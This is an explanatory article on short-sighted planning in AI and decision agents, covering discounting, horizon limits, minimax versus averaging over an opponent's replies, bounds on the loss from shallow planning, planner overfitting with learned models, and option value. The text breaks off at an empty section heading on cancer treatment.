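# Short-sighted planning and the failure to foresee an opponent's reply

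## How planning agents look ahead and how they miss a reply

A planning agent chooses an action by predicting its consequences and assigning them a value. Chess programs do this, and so does a person deciding whether to take a pawn. Almost no such agent can follow every consequence to the end, so an action that looks good where the prediction stops may turn out badly one step later. This happens most easily when the action provokes a response, such as when an opponent takes back more than the agent gained or a fish stock collapses after a record catch. Researchers call an agent myopic when it chooses by immediate or near-term reward and gives later consequences little or no weight.

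### States, rewards and the horizon

The usual formal description of such a choice is the Markov decision process. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, lists its five parts: a set of states (in a board game, the positions), a set of actions (the moves), the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, the reward for each such step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

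The discount factor, written gamma or γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. An agent that expects rewards r₀ now, r₁ a step later and r₂ after that values the sequence at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A late reward counts in full when the discount factor gamma is 1, as in Plaat's setup for chess and Go, and only the immediate reward counts when gamma is 0. The horizon, which is the number of future steps the agent considers, is a cruder limit because consequences beyond it don't count at all.

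In a made-up game, an agent chooses between two moves. "Grab" earns it 3 points immediately. The opponent then has ten replies, one of which reduces the agent's score by 8, while the other nine don't change it. "Consolidate" earns 0, and one of the ten replies to it reduces the agent's score by 1. Game programmers call one move by one player a ply, so a move and the reply to it make two plies. An agent that looks one ply ahead correctly compares 3 with 0 and chooses "Grab", but it doesn't consider the opponent's reply.

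### Valuing a move that someone will answer

To look further, the agent needs a game tree, in which each position branches into the positions one move away. The agent values these positions by working backwards from the ends of the branches. A position on its own turn is worth as much as the best move there, but to value a position on the opponent's turn, the agent has to assume something about how the opponent chooses.

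A minimax agent values a move by its outcome when the opponent makes the best replies. Grab is then worth 3 − 8 = −5 and Consolidate −1, so the agent consolidates. The other common approach is to treat replies as random and average over their outcomes. If all ten replies are equally likely, Grab is worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and Consolidate −0.1, so the agent grabs.

Which assumption works better depends on how often the opponent finds the damaging reply. Against an opponent who picks replies at random, the minimax agent scores 2.3 points less on average than it would by playing Grab. If the chance of the damaging reply is p for both moves, Grab is worth 3 − 8p and Consolidate is worth −p, so Grab is better only when p is below 3/7, or about 43%. An opponent who plays the best reply a little over a third of the time and moves at random otherwise exceeds that threshold.

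Discounting has the same effect as doubt about the reply, because both shrink the later costs by a common factor. With minimax replies and a discount factor γ, Grab is worth 3 − 8γ and Consolidate −γ, so the agent prefers Grab only if γ is below 3/7, the same threshold as before. Longer delays make Grab more attractive. An agent with a γ of 0.9, which seems patient, consolidates when the damage from either move is eight steps away but grabs when it is nine. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the discount reflects what the agent's designer wants.

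Real game trees are too big to search to the end. Plaat puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, and a tree with w moves at every position has wᵈ endpoints after d plies. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed searching some way ahead, scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, and choosing a move by minimax on those scores. Chess programs went on to use this compromise. An evaluation function scores a position without searching further. In chess it is typically a weighted sum of features such as the pieces left on the board, their freedom to move and the safety of the king.

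Monte Carlo tree search, which changed computer Go after 2006, does not need to try every move. It samples lines of play, takes more samples of moves that have done well so far, and passes averages back up the tree, whereas minimax passes back the worst case. Its standard form is UCT, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions it examines before it moves. With few visits, its estimate for Grab can be much closer to 2.2 than to −5.

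### Counterplay, with and without an opponent

Counterplay means replies from an opponent or a responsive environment that undo or punish the agent's gain. In the made-up game, counterplay is the single reply to Grab that loses the agent 8.

A forcing move, such as a check or a threat to capture in chess, leaves the other side few acceptable replies. The obligation to move can also force a bad reply on its own. *The horizon problem*, a set of University of Vermont course notes, gives a position from Fischer's 1971 match with Taimanov in which Black would rather pass. Moving the black king loses the knight it protects, and moving the knight lets a white pawn advance towards promotion.

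An agent can look further ahead with the same computation when its moves are forcing, because they leave the opponent few replies. If both sides have ten moves at every turn, a four-ply search ends in 10,000 positions. If each of the agent's ten moves allows only one reply, an eight-ply search ends in the same number. Shannon therefore wanted forcing lines analysed more deeply than quiet positions. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* states that a machine that doesn't do this falls into simple tactical traps.

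Even without an opponent, an environment responds to an agent, in the sense that matters for planning, when what happens next depends on what the agent did. A fish stock has no aims, but it responds to fishing because a heavy catch this year leaves fewer fish to breed for next year. A storm that would have come anyway is not a response to the fishing, even if it damages the fleet.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of dependence in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. They simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting pays more in any single round although both players do better if both cooperate. For each partner, they measured how much the agent's own last move changed the probability it gave to the partner cooperating next. The change was about 0.99 against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the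 other player's last move. It was between roughly −0.005 and 0.08 against the other fixed strategies, so for planning purposes those partners are closer to the storm than to an opponent who responds to the agent's moves.

Minimax is usually the wrong assumption for an environment without aims, because nothing there selects the worst outcome. The agent should use the actual probabilities of its action's effects. If the loss of fish is nearly certain, the average and worst cases are almost the same.

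### Three faults that lead to the same move

Suppose the opponent in the made-up game plays well, so that Consolidate is correct. Any one of three faults can make the agent choose Grab instead, even if everything else works. For the case of a faulty evaluation, suppose also that the damaging reply to Grab takes no points immediately but leaves a weakness that will eventually cost 8, and that the evaluation function counts only points already won or lost.

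| What is wrong | Depth | Assumed replies | Grab | Consolidate | Does more depth help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 plies | Worst case | −5 | −1 | Not needed |
| Horizon too short | 1 ply | None reached | 3 | 0 | Yes, once it covers the reply |
| Wrong model of the reply | 2 plies | Averaged | 2.2 | −0.1 | Not by itself |
| Evaluation misses the damage | 2 plies | Worst case | 3 | −1 | Only if the damage later shows in the score |

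A short horizon is the simplest fault to repair, because searching one ply deeper brings the reply into view and changes the agent's choice. The deeper search does have to reach the reply, and stopping just short of it doesn't help. In the experiments of *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which involved no opponent, a planner began a chain of preparatory steps only if it could see what they were for. In all five test worlds at each setting, a planner with a horizon of H steps reached the goal if and only if the chain was shorter than H. A horizon of four, for example, solved chains of three and failed on chains of four. A low discount factor also shortens the effective horizon, but the repair is to raise gamma, because a deeper search only finds more consequences that the agent then ignores.

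An agent with a wrong model of the opponent's reply considers the damaging move but misjudges how likely it is. If the game ends after that reply, averaging over another twenty plies still leaves Grab at 2.2. Deeper search can even make Grab look better. If the punishment takes two exact replies in a row, each one choice in ten, the averaging agent gives the sequence a one-in-a-hundred chance and values Grab at 2.92, even though a competent opponent plays both replies every time.

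*Expectimax*, Hajishirzi's lecture slides for a University of Washington course, compares two versions of a Pac-Man player. Both searched to depth 4 with an evaluation function that steered them away from trouble. They differed only in that one assumed the ghost would make the worst possible reply, while the other averaged over random replies. Against a ghost that hunted the player using a depth-2 search, the worst-case version won all five games with an average score of 483, while the averaging version won only one of five and averaged −303. Against a ghost that moved at random, both versions won every game, and the averaging version scored slightly higher, 503 to 493. In these games, treating a hunting ghost as random did the player far more harm than treating a random ghost as hostile. Five games per pairing is very few, but the gap against the hunting ghost is large.

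Simulations by Albarracin and colleagues suggest why planning further ahead does not solve the problem here. When they lengthened the agent's horizon from one round to two against tit-for-tat, its cooperation rate rose from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average payoff from 2.373 to 2.928. With a partner that hardly reciprocated, lengthening the horizon from one round to three left cooperation about the same or slightly lower; the largest drop was from 0.529 to 0.461. They explain that planning depth "magnifies the consequences encoded by the opponent model". If so, planning further ahead should also magnify the model's errors, but this is an inference, because they did not test how depth affects an agent deliberately given a false model.

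The remaining source of error is the evaluation function. In this case, the agent searches far enough and expects the right reply, but scores the resulting position as if the reply had done no harm. Plaat notes that such static scores work well only in quiet positions, because they don't account for upcoming captures and other tactics. Searching deeper often helps. If the weakness loses points four plies later, a search that reaches that depth will find the loss. Hajishirzi's slides state more generally that the quality of the evaluation function matters less the deeper in the tree it is applied.

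Searching deeper does not guarantee a better move. Plaat's book shows this with a small practice tree, whose numbers were chosen only for explanation. Three moves have true minimax values of 1, 2 and 1, so the middle one is correct. Each position also has a rough score for material, the pieces on the board. A one-ply search compares material scores of 2, 7 and 1 and picks the middle move. A two-ply minimax search on material gets 3, 2 and 1 and picks the first move, which is worse. Researchers call it search pathology when deeper minimax search enlarges the errors in the evaluation, and Plaat says it is uncommon in practice.

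The line between a short horizon and a poor evaluation is somewhat blurred. A perfect evaluation function would score the position after Grab at −5, so one ply of search would be enough. Either a longer search or a better evaluation could therefore fix the one-ply agent. The agent that averages over replies has a different problem. The sensible way to tell the faults apart is to check which single change would alter the agent's move.

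### Why the distinction decides what counts as evidence

A short horizon, a wrong model of the opponent's reply and a bad evaluation would each lead an agent to grab and lose, so seeing only that outcome reveals almost nothing about the cause. Evidence for a short horizon has to show that the move changes when the agent searches deeper and everything else stays the same. Evidence for a wrong model of the reply requires a comparison like the Pac-Man one. Evidence for a bad evaluation has to show that a better scoring function corrects the choice at the same depth and with the same assumed replies.

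Telling a search that stopped too early from a misjudged reply is easy with a program whose parts a researcher can swap. It is much harder with people and language models, because researchers have to infer how far ahead they search. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied both in games that include a small version of Othello. Othello has its own Grab, the move that flips the most discs right now but can leave the player short of moves later. In one game, a language-model agent with two legal moves left wrote that it needed to analyse concrete sequences. It then had to pass twice because it had no legal move, and lost by 12 discs to 24. Guo and colleagues class this as a failure to evaluate futures. They distinguish it from failures to work out the next board, such as when an agent in Four in a Row announced a winning move that did not win. That distinction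 is convincing, but the Othello game is harder to classify, since either stopping the search too early or misjudging a reply could have led to the same forced passes.

An agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how far ahead it plans. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models wrote out deep lines of play, but a strategy that ignored those lines best explained their moves.

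Research on short-sighted planning uses several kinds of evidence. Proofs such as those in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) show how much a planner loses when the decisive reward lies just past its horizon. Case reports from chess programs and constructed games show individual searches missing specific replies. Other researchers measure how far people and language models look ahead, set long tasks in which the current score is misleading, or train agents with a short horizon to see what changes.

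## Proofs about the cost of a short horizon

A short horizon can lead an agent to choose badly even without an opponent. The proofs below concern a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, so there is no reply to foresee. If the agent knows the rules exactly, it can go wrong only by looking too few steps ahead or by misjudging the states where its lookahead ends, and its loss can then be arbitrarily large. When the agent has to learn the rules from a small amount of data, however, looking less far ahead can improve its choices.

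### Greedy choice, wider search and one step of lookahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* contains three propositions about agents that score each available action and choose by those scores. The paper is about language models and treats their step-by-step reasoning as this kind of scoring, but the proofs would apply to any agent that chooses this way.

The first proposition concerns a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the score ranks action a above action b in some state. Then for any number M, however large, there is an environment in which the greedy agent gets no reward and the best plan gets a reward of M. The environment needs only two steps. Neither action gives an immediate reward. After a, the one remaining move gives a reward of 0, and after b it gives M. The agent takes a, so it ends with no reward. The paper calls an action like a a myopic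 trap, because it ranks high on the immediate score but leads to a much worse region of the task.

The immediate rewards are equal in this construction, so the agent chooses wrongly only because of the score. A similar construction works against an agent that chooses by immediate reward. If choosing a gives a reward of 1 now and choosing b gives M + 1 a step later, that agent chooses a and gets M less than b would have given.

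A natural remedy is to keep more than one plan. Beam search does this by keeping the B partial plans with the highest total score at each step. The second proposition shows that beam search can fail for any fixed B. The counterexample is an environment with B + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and a single good action that scores 0 but leads to a later reward of M. After one step, decoys fill all B places, so the search drops the good plan before reaching its reward.

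For any beam width, this proof constructs an environment with more decoys than the beam can hold. In a fixed environment with ten actions, a beam of width ten would keep every first move. But if the agent also used the total score to choose its final plan, it would still reject the good plan, because widening the beam doesn't change the scores and the good plan would have the lowest total.

The third proposition returns to the two-step environment. An agent that simulates each action and the move after it, then adds the two rewards, gets a total of 0 for a and M for b, so it chooses b. The paper calls this one step of lookahead, meaning one step beyond the action itself.

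An appendix shows that a trap can sit just beyond any fixed depth. There, k is the number of rewards the agent counts. The environment is a row of junctions, each with a good action and a decoy. Both lead through k steps that pay nothing. On the next step the good path pays R and the decoy path pays 0, and both arrive at the next junction. The agent sees a tie every time, and the proof assumes that it breaks ties in favour of the decoy. Over an episode of H steps it loses at least

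R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 101 steps and R = 1, an agent that counts one reward loses 50, one that counts nine loses 10, and one that counts 49 still loses 2. The tie may look contrived, but a tiny payment for choosing the decoy would lead the agent the same way without one.

These are all worst-case results. They prove that a damaging environment exists for each agent, but they don't establish how often an agent would encounter one.

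### What the score leaves out

The propositions depend on the paper's explicit assumption that the score need not reflect future return. This assumption lets the proof change the later reward without changing the score, so M can be anything.

A score that does include the future behaves very differently. The optimal action value, usually written Q\*, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of playing perfectly from then on:

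Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the best Q\*(s′, a′))

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) restates the textbook fact that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by taking the action with the highest Q\* in every state. In the two-step environment, Q\* is 0 for a and γM for b, so a greedy agent that scores actions by Q\* takes b without any search.

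Choosing one step at a time is therefore not a fault in itself, which limits what the propositions establish about language models. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that better local reasoning is not enough for long-horizon planning, whether it comes from prompting, beam search or reinforcement learning. The argument is weakest for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the returns its actions lead to. The paper describes such training as planning done offline and stored in the model's parameters, but objects that the trained model can't revise early commitments while acting. This matters only when the stored values are wrong, since an agent with an accurate Q\* would have nothing to revise.

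The paper uses experiments and a lookahead method called FLARE to examine how closely a real model's scores track future return.

### How fast the loss shrinks with depth

Most planning agents fall between these extremes, with an evaluation function that reflects the future imperfectly. A standard bound covers this case. Suppose the agent knows the environment's rules exactly. It searches k steps ahead, adds up the discounted rewards, and adds its estimate of the value of the state where the search stops. If that estimate is never wrong by more than e, and the agent searches again before every action, its total loss compared with perfect play is at most

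2γᵏe / (1 − γ)

The rewards inside the search are exact, so the only error comes from the estimate at the end, which the agent multiplies by γᵏ. The agent's value for any action is therefore wrong by at most γᵏe. In the worst case it overrates the action it takes and underrates the best action, each by γᵏe, so one decision loses at most 2γᵏe. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and a mistake t steps from now is discounted by γᵗ. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the total loss is at most 2γᵏe/(1 − γ).

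With γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the bound is 38 for a one-step search, about 24 for ten steps and about 3 for fifty. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so no agent can lose more than 20 and the bounds of 38 and 24 add no information. The bound drops below 20 only at fourteen steps, even though an error of 1 is just 5% of the range of possible totals.

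The formula can also be used to compare deeper search with better evaluation. At this discount factor the bound halves about every thirteen and a half steps, so halving the error of the estimate lowers the bound about as much as searching that much further. With ten actions in each state, thirteen more steps would multiply the number of plans by 10¹³. An agent with no evaluation function, which treats everything beyond its horizon as worth 0, can be wrong by as much as 20. Its bound at fifty steps is about 62, which is more than the agent could lose.

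Each added step improves the guarantee, but a particular deeper search can still make a worse choice than a shallower one, as in the practice tree from Plaat's textbook. Both the derivation and the proposition about one step of lookahead assume that the agent simulates its environment without error.

### Why a learned model can favour a shorter horizon

An agent that learns its environment's rules from experience has only an estimate of them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, asked how far ahead such an agent should plan. They distinguished the discount factor used to evaluate the agent's behaviour, γeval, which is part of the task, from the one the agent uses when it plans, γ. People had long set γ below γeval to save computation. Jiang and colleagues showed that a lower γ can also lead to better behaviour.

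Suppose an action leads to a high-reward region 30% of the time, but the agent has tried it twice and got there both times. Its estimated probability of success is now 100%. This error hardly matters when γ is near 0, because the agent goes by the immediate reward, but when γ is near 1 the agent may build its whole plan around that action.

They made this precise by holding the rewards fixed and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. The set never shrinks as γ rises. For 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. They also estimated how the count grows in randomly generated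 environments and found a gradual rise, so a small change in γ should have a moderate effect. A planner with a long horizon thus has more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that looks good only because of sampling error. Arumugam and colleagues named this problem planner overfitting.

The resulting bound has two parts. Suppose the agent has n samples of what follows each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Then, except with probability p, its loss is at most

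(γeval − γ) Rmax / ((1 − γeval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2 |S| |A| |Π| / p) / 2n )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The part before the plus sign, the horizon term, bounds what the agent would lose by planning over too short a horizon even with a perfect model. It falls to zero as γ approaches γeval. The part after the plus sign, the data term, bounds the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more samples.

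The table shows the results for 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, a γeval of 0.99 and 95% confidence. For simplicity, all 1,024 policies are counted in every row.

| Planning γ | Horizon term | Data term, n = 1,000 | Total | Data term, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 16.5 | 106.5 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
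| 0.98 | 50 | 412.6 | 462.6 | 13.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

With a thousand samples, the lowest total is at γ = 0.5, and with a million it is at 0.99. These totals are very weak guarantees, since no policy can lose more than 100 here. Jiang and colleagues measured average losses below 5 in a typical random environment of this size, with far less data. The bound is useful for predicting which way the best horizon moves as the amount of data grows, but not for choosing a particular value of γ.

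Their experiments support that direction. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and for each one drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. Loss plotted against γ was U-shaped. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, although the task's own discount factor was 0.99. If 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures the horizon in steps, the best planners looked two or three steps ahead in a task with a horizon of a hundred. However, random environments may favor short horizons unusually strongly, because each action can lead to half the states and long chains of preparation are rare.

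Limited search may also make an intermediate planning depth best, even when the model is accurate. Jiang and colleagues also ran UCT on RockSample, a test problem with hidden information. The simulator was accurate, but the search could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 lines of play per decision. An intermediate depth earned the most at each limit, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Too little search seems to have the same effect as too little data, because in both cases the agent estimates the future from a small sample.

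A short horizon is only one way to reduce planner overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at its full value and had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random. Such an agent can't rely on a precise sequence of actions, so its plan fits the model's errors less closely. Much as with lowering γ, a moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data accumulated. Both methods restrict which plans the agent can choose.

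An agent can choose its γ by cross-validation, planning on one part of its data and testing the plan on the rest. In the random environments, Jiang and colleagues found that this came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, and no single fixed value did well across all sizes. They warn that a small test set can favour short-sighted policies.

Other researchers have let the horizon vary as the agent learns. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that meets a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned about their rules. Its bound on average loss falls as tasks accumulate, and the agent can plan further ahead in each new task even without more data per task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error builds up around it. This seems sensible because a model is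 rarely equally accurate in every state. In the paper's experiments, the agent learned good behaviour from less experience than the baselines needed.

### Environments in which shallow planning loses little

Even with a perfect model, looking further ahead eventually stops changing what the agent does. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) describes how, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stays the same once the discount factor γ is above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor.

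Research on electricity storage puts a similar idea to practical use. For example, an operator may schedule a battery's charging and discharging for the next day but plan over a longer period. *How long is long enough?* (2024) calls the planning period a forecast horizon if the decisions for that day are optimal whatever prices come after the period ends. Any longer period is then also a forecast horizon. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the point where profit stops rising under perfect information from the horizon that works best when forecasts are uncertain. Planning past that point only wastes computation if the operator knows the prices, but unreliable forecasts may be a reason to stop earlier.

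These results say that a long enough horizon exists, but not how much an agent loses by stopping short of it. In 2016, Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, addressed that question for accurate models. ("MDP" is short for Markov decision process.) They identified properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss. Lefebvre and Durand restate two of them:

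- **Value-function variation**, written κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy for the planning γ. If κ is small, it hardly matters where the agent ends up.
- **Action variation**, written δ, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It runs from 0, when the action makes no difference, to 2, when two actions can lead to entirely different states.

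If γ\* is the Blackwell discount factor, an agent that plans with a smaller γ loses at most

(δ/2) κ (γ\* − γ) / ((1 − γ\*)(1 − γ\*(1 − δ/2)))

The bound is zero if either κ or δ is zero. When δ is zero, the environment doesn't respond to the agent, as with the storm in the fishing example, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect the results of later ones. With a fish stock, neither quantity is zero, since a depleted stock is worth much less than a healthy one.

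A myopic agent is protected when its actions have almost no influence on the next state, but it may not be when that influence is moderately weak. With γ\* = 0.95 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 9κ at the maximum action variation of 2, about 6.2κ at a tenth of that variation, and about 1.5κ at a hundredth. An agent that barely affects each step can still drift far from the best path over many steps.

Lefebvre and Durand then bounded the total loss in terms of both these properties and errors in the model. They also considered agents that see only part of the state, as most real ones do. Their theory and experiments support the idea that a shorter horizon might help these agents too.

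### Planning with learned simulators

Model error also limits planners outside ten-state environments. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces a world model, or learned simulator, for simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Its planner tries sequences of actions in the learned simulator. For each sequence, it adds the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the last state, as in the k-step bound. By default, it plans six steps ahead.

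The simulator's errors matter more as the horizon gets longer. *HaM-World* explains that each step's prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up. Predicted states can drift together until the planner can no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones. A longer plan is also harder to search for, because it has more actions to get right and the planner evaluates only 128 candidates at a time by default.

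To slow this build-up, the system gives its simulator a memory of past observations and actions, and a mild bias towards motion that conserves a learned form of energy. Over the few steps its planner looks ahead, the system's prediction error was 45% of the error of TD-MPC2, a rival system. Its average score over training, across six tasks, was 10.3% higher than TD-MPC2's. That fits the idea that prediction errors over several steps make planners perform worse. But the two systems differ in other ways too, and both used fixed horizons, one of six steps and the other of five, so the comparison doesn't show how much further ahead a planner could look with a better simulator.

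A simulator's accuracy over one step may be a poor guide to whether it can support longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports on a reproduction of a world model called LeWorldModel, in which three saved versions of the model faced identical episodes of a goal-reaching task. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst planner of the three. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model makes some plans stand out more sharply, so the planner commits to extreme actions whose bad effects don't show until the horizon ends. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three versions are too few to rule that out as the cause.

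In the same experiments, the success rate across the three versions ranged from 12% to 54% with one search budget and from 14% to 80% with another, depending on the distance to the goal. The same planner could therefore look competent or nearly useless if a single success rate were reported without its horizon.

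## Trading later safety for present gain

Some actions raise an agent's reward now by using up something that would have protected it later. A chess player can win a pawn with a piece that was guarding the king, a company can save money by running down its spare parts, and a landowner can build on a meadow that nobody could restore. The king's guard, the spare parts and the option of keeping the meadow earn nothing until they are needed, so an agent that adds up rewards will treat them as worthless unless it plans far enough ahead to include that time.

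### When the trade pays

Suppose an action adds g to the agent's reward now, and adds q to the chance that the agent loses everything it would have earned afterwards. If V is the value of carrying on undamaged, the action pays when

g > q × V

The agent collects the gain g immediately, so it is usually the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. A short horizon leaves out later earnings, so the estimate of V is too low.

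Take an agent with a safe policy that earns 1 a step and a shortcut that earns 1.2. After each step on the shortcut there is a 2% chance of ruin, which ends all further earnings. Over N steps, the shortcut earns on average

1.2 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98ᴺ⁻¹) = 60 × (1 − 0.98ᴺ)

| Steps in the task | Always safe | Always the shortcut | Safe until the last ten steps, then the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
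| 10 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.9 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 101.0 |

Always taking the shortcut earns no more than 60 on average, however long the task is. The shortcut is still the right choice in the last ten steps. Each step on it gains an extra 0.2 but carries a 2% chance of losing V, the expected reward from the remaining steps, so it is worthwhile only when V is below 10.

An agent that replans at every step with a ten-step horizon does badly on a long task because it always treats the next ten steps as the last ten. In the hundred-step task, it takes the shortcut every time, has an 87% chance of ruin by the end and earns about half of what it could have. In an endless version of the task, a discount factor γ below about 0.91 also favours the shortcut.

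After ten steps, about five in six agents on the shortcut have earned 12, while every safe agent has earned 10. Someone who ranked the agents by their results so far would pick the shortcut, even though it is a mistake.

### An opponent who looks for the weakness

In that example the risk was fixed at 2%, like the chance of a storm. Now suppose the shortcut is dangerous because one of an opponent's fifty possible replies ruins the agent. Opponents who reply without looking for a weakness choose that reply 2% of the time, so the rate of ruin in a record of ordinary play is the same 2%.

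If the opponent knows the reply, they play it at once and the shortcut earns 1.2 in total. An opponent who doesn't know the reply but tries each possible one once finds it after 25.5 steps on average, so the agent earns 30.6 instead of 52. If the agent then plays a second game in the same way, that game lasts one step because the opponent now knows the reply. When q is 100%, the shortcut is worth taking only on the last step of the task.

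The estimate from ordinary play is too low because it measures how often people find the weakness by accident, while an opponent can search for it deliberately. Collecting more of the same data would only make the 2% figure more precise. Rarer weaknesses may not appear in the record at all. If one reply in ten thousand is ruinous, a thousand steps of ordinary play have a 90% chance of containing no ruinous reply, and the agent may conclude that the shortcut carries no risk.

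Even without a mind to plan the reply, a population will find the weakness if many variants respond in different ways and the successful ones multiply, as happens with bacteria and cancer cells.

### The value of a choice that is still open

The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out part of this theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later but can never undo the development. The planner is unsure how much preserving the land is worth but will learn more over time. Arrow and Fisher showed that leaving the land alone has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits omits. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

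An example with invented numbers shows where the extra value comes from. Building now earns 2 now and 10 in the next period. The wild land earns nothing now, and in the next period it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. Building now earns 12 in total, and preserving the land for good earns 9 on average, so a planner who compares only these two plans builds.

A planner who waits to learn what the land is worth can do better than one who decides now. If the land turns out to be worth 0, the planner builds then and earns 10. If it turns out to be worth 18, the planner keeps it, so the average is 14. Waiting gives up the 2 that building would have earned in the present period. But choosing after the value is known raises the average from 10, the value of building later whatever happens, to 14. That difference of 4 is the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike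 of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

A planner can look further ahead and still miss the value of keeping a later choice open. For example, a planner who decides to build on undeveloped land may have considered both the present and the later period, but valued the undeveloped land as if the later choice were already fixed. In a game program, this would be a fault in the evaluation function. The same problem arises against an opponent, whose next move is information that hasn't arrived yet. An agent can answer that move only if it can still change course.

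Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. If the planner could learn the land's value only by building on part of it, waiting would provide no information and the case for delay would be weaker.

### Designs that fit the expected dangers too closely

An agent can also leave itself exposed by moving its protection to where trouble usually comes from. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle (1999) studied systems that design or natural selection has optimised for high output despite some hazard. These systems are robust to the disturbances that shaped them but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. The sizes of their losses follow a power law, so very large losses are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest.

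The standard example is a forest in which sparks start fires and the owner wants to keep as many trees as possible. In a much simplified version, the owner has two woods of 100 hectares each, and nine sparks in ten fall in the west wood. The owner can afford enough firebreaks to divide the woods into twelve blocks in all, and a fire burns the whole block in which it starts. The average loss is lowest when the owner divides the west wood into nine small blocks and the east wood into three large ones.

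| Where fires start | Average loss, nine blocks west and three east | Average loss, six blocks in each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the west, as expected | 13.3 hectares | 16.7 hectares |
| 90% in the east | 31.1 hectares | 16.7 hectares |
| Wherever an arsonist can burn most | 33.3 hectares | 16.7 hectares |

The owner has judged the sparks correctly. The tuned layout saves 3.3 hectares in an ordinary fire because it leaves the east wood weakly protected, and an arsonist could see that from a map.

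*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves Carlson and Doyle's forest model exactly. It reports that maximising the average yield does produce disastrous fires often enough to matter, but that they become much rarer if the designer also gives extra weight to large losses. In the two woods, an owner with that preference would move towards the even layout, which halves the largest possible fire.

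### What a safety margin costs

The even layout, however, loses an extra 3.3 hectares in every ordinary fire, so on average it does better only if arsonists set more than one fire in six. The shortcut can also be worth taking for a long time. If its true chance of ruin is 0.1% a step and nobody is looking for the weakness, it earns about 114 over a hundred steps. An agent that always plays safe earns 14 less to avoid a ruin that probably would not have happened.

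Spending on protection can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that money spent on equipment with a single use is hard to recover, and gives fishing fleets as the usual example. If a safeguard requires such spending, the argument for keeping options open can favour delaying it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the environmental argument to Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a firm can gain by postponing an irreversible investment that already looks profitable.

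Whether a margin is worth the present gain given up for it therefore depends on q and V, which are both hard to measure outside made-up examples. Cancer treatment is one of the few fields in which people have deliberately given up a present gain to keep a protection and recorded what happened.

### Holding treatment back in cancer

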